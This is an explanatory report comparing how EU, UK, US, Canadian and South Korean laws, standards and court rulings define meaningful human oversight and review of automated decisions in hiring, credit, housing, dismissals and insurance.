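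Many tools may stay outside the rules for longer, because a system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A chain that buys a recruitment tool in 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting either article unless the provider substantially redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities do not have this indefinite exemption and must comply even without a redesign. Since February 2025, according to Legal 500, employers have also had to ensure that staff who use AI understand it adequately.

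The maximum fine for breaching Article 26, or the provider's duty to meet Article 14, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. The Act's best-known maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is for prohibited practices.

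### The unfinished standard

Providers will probably look for the meaning of "effective" in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. No such standard exists yet for human oversight. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first one under the Act, on quality management, gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17.

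The draft standard on human oversight has changed its number, which can confuse readers of older guidance. Originally, prEN 18229-1 was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version of that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight is now in prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment in Germany until 7 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three parts of the series as still under development.

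The headings of the new draft cover several matters that Article 14 leaves vague. One section deals with the time available to react, and another with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it may be with fast-acting AI agents. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has a section on testing for automation bias, separate from the one on awareness, which is a step towards what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted. It also includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other in biometric identification. But DIN describes the document as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may give employers much less help with workload and staffing.

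Objections to the draft oversight standard may not affect its first edition. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, decided in 2025 to speed up their work on AI. Under the procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers could gain the presumption of conformity from a text with known, uncorrected faults. Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards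 for AI* (2026).

### Spain's guideline

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published more practical advice in a guide to human oversight, which is not legally binding (AESIA, 2025). It wrote the guide as part of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. AESIA revised the guide on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus, and says it will update it once that law passes. The revision still refers to the standard by its old number.

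Its most distinctive suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether users notice them. The recruitment tool might, for instance, rank a plainly unqualified applicant first. The provider would build the mode, and the employer would use it to test and train recruiters before they handle real applications. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm someone. Unlike a warning notice, the mode shows whether people can detect mistakes. However, recruiters who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are in their normal work.

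The guide also usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of aid for families and an official has to validate each proposal. Article 14 does not require a human in the loop, so a provider could comply with the Act without following the guide. The recommendation makes sense for refusals of aid, but reviewing each case in every high-risk system would bring staffing costs and rubber-stamping.

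### When review replaces a label

One rule about human review already applies. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI was involved. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A local newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written report on a council meeting without a label if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.

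Unlike Articles 14 and 26, this rule makes review optional, and the publisher can either check the text or label it. Deepfakes, however, must be disclosed even if someone has examined them carefully.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises as requiring substantive human review, not a cursory check. A material change by AI after the sign-off ends the exemption. If the newspaper's editor approves the council report and AI then rewrites it for the website, the new version needs either another review or a label.

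The Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026. Its signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication, and media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Breaking the labelling rule can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover, the trade site PPC Land reports. A reader who sees an unlabelled article cannot tell whether an editor checked it, whether a person wrote it or whether the publisher broke the rule. An authority would need the publisher's internal records to find out.

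## When does a person's part in a decision count as meaningful?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision in which a person had a meaningful part, as the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). This is a much bigger exemption than the one that lets a newspaper publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it.

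Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble lists two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

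If a loan officer really considered the application, Article 22 gives the applicant none of these rights. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rules on accuracy and fairness.

In joint guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes these guidelines in its 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, and concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no expected rate of overrides, so courts have had to judge particular arrangements.

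### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

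The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. SCHUFA, the credit agency, clearly produced the score by automated means. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score also affected OQ significantly. Because it played "a determining role" in whether someone got credit, Article 22 prohibited SCHUFA from calculating it unless an exception applied.

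The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

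This reasoning places the decision before the human review. A bank employee may well have looked at OQ's application before the bank refused it. The CJEU did not examine what that employee did because, under its reasoning, the decision already existed when SCHUFA's software produced the score. A person who acts afterwards and nearly always follows the score does not make that earlier step less automated.

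The Dutch government has applied the same reasoning outside credit. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), the state secretary for justice wrote to parliament about software that selects people for checks. The letter says a decision is automated if it depends mainly on an automated assessment, even if a human takes the final step. For the human's part to count as meaningful, they must understand the automated process and its influence on the outcome, and be able to judge whether selecting this particular person is justified.

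But a reviewer may agree with a score nearly every time because it is nearly always right. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive low scores and 30 of those scores are wrong. A careful loan officer who notices 70% of the errors overturns 21 refusals and follows the score in 97.9% of cases. An officer who never opens a file follows it in 100%. Both follow it "in almost all cases", so a high rate of agreement alone cannot prove rubber-stamping. It makes more sense to read "determining role" as a question of cause, namely whether the bank would have refused the loan without the score. To find out, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output and then comparing the two.

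Another difficulty is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how its buyer uses it. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion, but not when another bank weighs it among other things. A credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it cannot know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit agencies' scores as decisions. This would be easier to apply, but it would also cover scores that lenders hardly look at.

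Automated scores can affect minor contracts too. In a case the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

### Uber's two reviewers

Courts in Amsterdam examined the role of human reviewers more directly in a case about Uber, which had closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. Employees in a specialised risk team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement in March 2021, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

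On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view for three of the four drivers. Uber's procedure looked adequate on paper, and its internal rules required staff to consider facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures of drivers whom the risk team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. The court concluded that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

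The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible.

Requiring two people to agree is therefore not a sufficient defence if the company cannot show what they considered. That seems fair, since the company has the records and the driver does not. The interview convinced the court in this case, but the ruling does not mean that a reviewer must always speak to the person concerned. A serious review could rely on documents alone.

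Because of the interview, Uber also did not have to explain the algorithm's logic to the fourth driver. The court held that the right to this information covers only solely automated decisions, so only the other three drivers were entitled to it. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a human's decision, and that the person affected then needs an explanation too. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that the Austrian interpretation will prevail.

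Uber has since faced a much larger penalty over decisions with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined it €824,990,000, after a French human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated accounts without warning or human involvement, and that computers sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

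### The Dutch authority's four groups of factors

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the guidance gives examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March 2025 consultation draft shows what the authority has in mind for each.

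The questions about people cover whether reviewers can use information that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person can master both the subject and the algorithm, the authority suggests using a team.

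Technology and design can influence reviewers before they start thinking about a case. A fraud score in red suggests guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how reviewers read everything after it. The draft suggests sometimes giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, or mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected. Reviewers then cannot assume everyone they review is a likely fraudster.

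Under process, the authority looks at timing, workload and the reviewer's power to change the outcome. Intervention is generally less meaningful if the reviewer sees only a finished result, particularly one that nobody can explain. It is also less meaningful the less time reviewers have, although the draft sets no ideal number of minutes because that depends on the decision. Reviewers need the power to change the outcome in practice as well as on paper. In one example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. Reviewers may also hesitate to disagree if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

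Governance covers how an organisation introduces the arrangement, trains its reviewers, and tests and monitors the results.

The authority says the draft is not a checklist and that not every question applies to every process. This makes the draft harder to satisfy mechanically, but leaves employers unsure how many weaknesses their reviews can have before the reviews no longer count as meaningful. The authority also warns that focusing on these details can hide the larger problem that the decision itself may be unethical, however well someone reviews it.

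### The UK's new articles

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles put the test in the law itself by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

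Failing the test now has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations can generally take solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three EU exceptions, as long as they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

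On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on draft guidance to the new articles. The ICO said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the previous version once it finalised the new one. It also plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

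Employers seem to often misjudge whether a person's part in a decision is meaningful. Over 30 employers volunteered evidence for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. The report found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, and that their safeguards fall short of what the law requires. Because this was not an audit and the employers chose to take part, it cannot show how common the problem is nationally. But employers who expected to be found in breach had little reason to volunteer, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

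The ICO also wants meaningful involvement to be consistent for all candidates within a hiring stage. If a recruiter carefully reads the CVs that a tool scores between 40 and 60 but lets the tool reject everyone below 40, the candidates below 40 have still received a solely automated rejection.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Under § 7001(e), technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or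 change the decision based on that analysis.

If a business fails any part of the test, it must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, give them access to information about its use, and assess the risks. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

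An earlier draft was much broader. It also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor. The draft rules could have applied to a manager who carefully weighed a software score against an interview, but the final rules do not.

Businesses wanted an even narrower definition, and some argued that the rules should cover only fully automated systems. Others objected that the change would let companies avoid the rules with minimal human involvement, as they said companies had done with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. One proposal was to add a requirement to the test that reviewers have enough time and resources.

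In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both sides' arguments. It argued that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. These replies are not part of the regulation, and a company could dispute them in court, but they show how the agency interprets the rules it enforces.

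### One recruiter and 300 CVs

Suppose a tool ranks 300 applicants for a job and recommends 30 for interview. A recruiter reviews the list in an hour, an average of 12 seconds per CV, changes two of the tool's recommendations and approves the other 298. The recruiter is experienced, understands the ranking and has full authority to change it.

| Test | What it turns on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
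| EU guidelines | Whether someone with authority and competence considered all the relevant data | Fails, because 12 seconds is too short to consider most CVs |
| SCHUFA judgment | Whether the ranking plays a determining role | Automated, if a low rank nearly always leads to rejection |
| Amsterdam appeal ruling | Whether the employer can show that its staff influenced the decisions | Probably fails, since two changes are weak evidence about the other 298 applicants |
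| Dutch guidance | People, technology and design, process, governance | Does well on competence and formal authority, badly on workload and on seeing the ranking first |
| UK Article 22A | Whether there was meaningful human involvement for each applicant | Probably fails, but the employer may continue if it provides the safeguards |
| California § 7001(e) | Knowledge, analysis and authority | Fails on analysis |

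All six tests suggest that the recruiter's part in the decision was not meaningful, mainly because the review was so short. The recruiter's knowledge and authority do not help applicants whose CVs the recruiter barely looked at.

Twelve seconds could be enough for a simpler decision. If the job requires a lorry licence and the tool only checks whether each applicant has one, the recruiter can confirm that at a glance and correct any mistakes. The Dutch authority notes that organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention when an algorithm follows simple rules. A ranking that combines dozens of features of a CV is harder to check, because the recruiter would have to form their own view of the applicant and compare it with the ranking.

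The recruiter could instead spend the hour on the top 40 CVs, at 90 seconds each. This might be a better use of the time, since the employer would choose its interviewees more carefully. But no person would then be involved in rejecting the other 260 applicants.

### Why employers add a nominal reviewer

Under each of these laws, an organisation owes people a set of duties only if human involvement in a decision falls below a cut-off. An employer can therefore gain a lot from making a small amount of involvement look like enough.

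Reading all 300 CVs properly, at four minutes each, would take 20 hours. If the employer openly automated the decisions and 5% of the 270 rejected applicants asked for a human review, at 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about four and a half hours. A nominal reviewer would take one hour, and the employer would have no reviews to carry out afterwards unless someone proved that the reviewer's involvement was a sham.

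In the EU, an organisation that openly automates decisions also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. An employer with 300 CVs would find it hard to argue that automation was necessary for a contract, since one person could read them all in less than three working days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate package from the Digital Omnibus on AI, to let organisations use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely" in Article 22, so a decision with meaningful human involvement would still fall outside the article. But open automation would be easier to justify, so employers would have less reason to pretend that somebody was reviewing the applications.

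UK law has already reduced the incentive in a similar way, because an employer that admits its decisions are automated can usually keep automating them. It still has to explain those decisions and handle objections, so some incentive remains.

The courts have made nominal review riskier, but it is still hard to detect. A rejected applicant sees only a letter and cannot tell whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on the application or none. The Uber drivers had union support and still needed an appeal to establish that the reviews were symbolic. The ICO learned about employers' practices because the employers volunteered the information. Unless regulators routinely ask for time stamps and override records, a company may reasonably expect that nobody will check.

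Laws could remove most of the incentive by making people's rights depend on how much the software influences a decision, whether or not a human also took part. The employer would then owe the 270 rejected applicants the same explanation with or without a recruiter's approval. Canada's directive already covers partial automation, and California's earlier draft would have moved in this direction. The drawback, which businesses raised in California, is that the rules might cover even basic software for tracking safety or working out routine bonuses. Such a law would also need a threshold, and companies would argue about whether a score was a key factor instead of whether a reviewer had really reviewed it.

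## Which laws make a person decide or review individual cases?

Some laws require a person to act before a decision takes effect. Others let an organisation use software to decide, and give the person affected a right to ask for a human review afterwards. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for review afterwards. California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires a human check beforehand when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

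### Review on request in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado Act on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It replaced a broader 2024 AI law that the state never implemented. The new Act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits when a tool's output "materially influences" them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that companies therefore cannot avoid the Act just by having someone review each output. California's privacy regulations, by contrast, do not apply if the human involvement passes their three-part test.

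Suppose a Denver rental company uses a tool to score apartment applicants, and on 1 February 2027 it refuses an applicant with a low score. The company must already have told applicants about the tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice. By 3 March it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review.

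Staney (2026) reports in a recruitment newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, that rules the state adopted in November give a company 10 days to confirm such a request and 45 days to complete the review. If the applicant asks on 3 March, the review could end as late as 17 April, 75 days after the refusal. By then the company will probably have let the flat to someone else. The review could still remove an eviction record that belongs to another person with the same name, which would help with the next application. But this kind of right is more useful when the company can correct the decision later, as with loan terms or an energy subsidy.

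Applicants may also have to decide whether to ask for a review without knowing why the company refused them. The August draft of Colorado's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to give the principal reasons. The October revision dropped this as a separate requirement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Applicants can dispute an eviction that never happened if they know the refusal rested on it, but they have much less to say if they know only that a score played a part.

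### What the reviewer must do

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review." The company designates the reviewer, who must have authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The definition doesn't bar the company from choosing the employee who made the original refusal. The August draft would have required a different reviewer whenever feasible, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. The October revision also allowed outside reviewers if the contract kept the company from influencing individual outcomes.

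The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For the flat, this could mean payslips and a reference from a previous landlord, rather than the score the tool derived from such records. The word "available" may weaken the requirement. If the tool used a data broker's file and the company never collected payslips, the reviewer may have little to read unless the applicant sends something.

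The Act also requires training for the review, but it sets no minimum amount and does not say how long a review should take.

The reviewer must not "default to the system output", a rule meant to prevent automation bias and rubber-stamping. This is the hardest element to check from outside, because a high rate of agreement with the tool does not prove rubber-stamping. Notes on what the reviewer opened and why they agreed would be better evidence. The Act requires companies to keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years, compared with six months for the logs that deployers must keep under the EU's AI Act.

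Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors behind it. The tool's developer must supply documentation for this, including instructions for human review where applicable, but need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. A reviewer might learn that rental history counted most without learning how much it counted, which is enough to catch an eviction record attached to the wrong person but probably not to notice that the tool gives a ten-year-old late payment far too much weight.

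Staney quotes the adopted rules as stating that AI "may not assist" in the review. The October draft made an exception for tools that only summarise, translate or organise information. A summary can leave out the one payslip that contradicts the score, but without these tools reviewers will get through fewer files.

### When a company can decline

A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, this depends on factors that include the potential harm to the consumer, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified people, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence. The October draft went further, presuming that a review was reasonable when a decision caused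 a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless the company could show, for instance, that a review was technically or financially impossible.

Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year with the help of a tool, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. An employer that saves thousands of hours by using the tool could hardly call this unreasonable. If half the applicants asked, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and a small employer might be able to argue that this is unreasonable. So a company can refuse reviews more easily when more people ask for them.

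### Showing that a score did not matter

Colorado's statute focuses on whether the tool influenced the outcome rather than whether a person was involved. For it to apply, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result. The August draft offered two possible tests for a trivial factor, and Byte Back thought one of them would make it easier for companies to argue that their tools fell outside the Act.

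The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, presume that a score or ranking materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the process. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the tool also help the employer's case. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review.

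Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a more common practice, in which a tool ranks several hundred applicants and the manager mainly interviews those at the top. A person makes the final choice, but the ranking may still have materially influenced the outcome, because it largely determined whom the manager met.

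The Act can therefore stop covering a tool if a person carefully reviews cases before the decision, and a rejected applicant then loses the right to a review afterwards. This gives employers back some of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Colorado limits that incentive by requiring the employer to produce the evidence, much as the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to do. An employer with no record of what its managers read will struggle to rebut the presumption.

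### Who can enforce the Act, and against whom

The Colorado Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they are not yet final. The attorney general must first give a formal opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement for longer. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that request, which would give it until about 17 December. Companies' duties still begin on 1 January, but only the attorney general can enforce them because the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. At first, a company could probably ignore a request for review without immediate consequences.

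Enforcement may stay light after that. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation that is still fixable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Consumers might instead worry that enforcement will be too weak, because the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of an extra employee.

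Several large groups of decisions also fall outside the Act. It mostly exempts health-care providers and insurers that are subject to the federal health privacy law, except as employers. Other insurers do not have to offer this review if they comply with a separate Colorado statute on algorithms. Although the Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, the department stated in October that it does not apply to state and local governments. A public benefit office in Colorado could therefore use software to refuse applicants without owing them a review under this law. The Act would probably not protect drivers like those who sued Uber either, because it covers work that may create an employer-employee relationship and excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology.

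### California's check before a dismissal

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result.

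This protects workers earlier than Colorado's law does, because the review happens while they still have the job. How much it protects them depends on the evidence the reviewer uses. The law accepts either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations and interviews with witnesses.

Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for 40 minutes of inactivity because the scanner's battery died. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will find the same gap and corroborate the output, while one who asks the shift supervisor may learn about the battery. Both reviews appear to meet the requirement, but the first could not have uncovered the mistake.

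An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026), was stricter. It required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, and it covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of workers. National Law Review describes the enacted limits as applying to discipline and termination.

The law does not define "primarily relies". If an attendance system recommends a dismissal and a manager who knows the worker agrees after five minutes' thought, the employer could argue that the manager's judgement was the main basis. The burden of proof limits how much this vagueness helps employers. Once a worker or official shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

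The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper check takes a manager three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180. If the penalty were the only sanction, checking would save an employer money only if it expected the state to penalise more than about a third of the checks it skipped. Public prosecutors can also sue for court orders and punitive damages, which could change that calculation. Workers may also try to bring claims under a California statute that lets them enforce the labour code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues. A union agreement can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly and meets certain other conditions.

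Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, he objected that it would impose unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even the most innocuous tools, and said he wanted to see first how well the state's privacy regulations worked. SB 947 addresses the first objection by requiring notice only after a disciplinary or dismissal decision based primarily on a system.

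### Doctors and insurance claims

California requires a person to decide some health insurance cases. The Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since 1 January 2025, lets insurers use AI to help review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

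The rule requires human effort where a mistake would leave a patient without care, and insurers can still use software to speed up approvals. Its competence requirement is also easier to check than Colorado's training requirement, because a regulator can look up a licence. But a licence does not show that the physician opened the file. An insurer could meet the licence requirement while giving its physicians 50 denials an hour to sign, which would leave 72 seconds for each patient.

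Colorado has passed HB 26-1139, a law on AI in health insurers' coverage decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

### Government decisions and South Korea's Act

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not require a person to make each decision. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using systems that fell short unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Because the memorandum is executive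 policy, a later administration can replace it without Congress.

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest of its four impact levels, which depend partly on how long the effects last and how easily the government can reverse them. The directive has no list like Colorado's of what a reviewer must consider, so an official who signs without reading might still formally be the person who decided.

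South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's AI Act. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as hiring, lending and health care, must ensure that people manage and supervise it, but the Act does not require a person to decide or review each case. A business that neglects supervision can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem, and the Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

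Of all these rules, California's insurance law comes closest to requiring a qualified person to review evidence about the individual before a decision is made. This was easier in medicine, which already had licensed professionals and a file on every patient.

| Rule | Who reviews | Before or after the decision | On what evidence | With what authority | If the organisation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
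| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | A trained person whom the company designates | After, on request, if commercially reasonable | Relevant, available primary evidence | To approve, modify or override | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | A person whom the employer directs | Before, if the employer primarily relies on a system | The system's own data or other supporting information | To rule out use of the output | $500 per violation, and possible lawsuits by public prosecutors |
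| California SB 1120 (since 1 January 2025) | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Before any denial, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity | Medical history, individual circumstances and the provider's recommendation | To decide on medical necessity | Penalties from state regulators |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (issued April 2025) | Staff whom the agency trains | Oversight during use; review afterwards where appropriate | Not specified | To intervene, or to reconsider on appeal | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
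| Canada's directive | A federal official | Before, at the upper two impact levels | Not specified | To make the final decision | Internal government measures |
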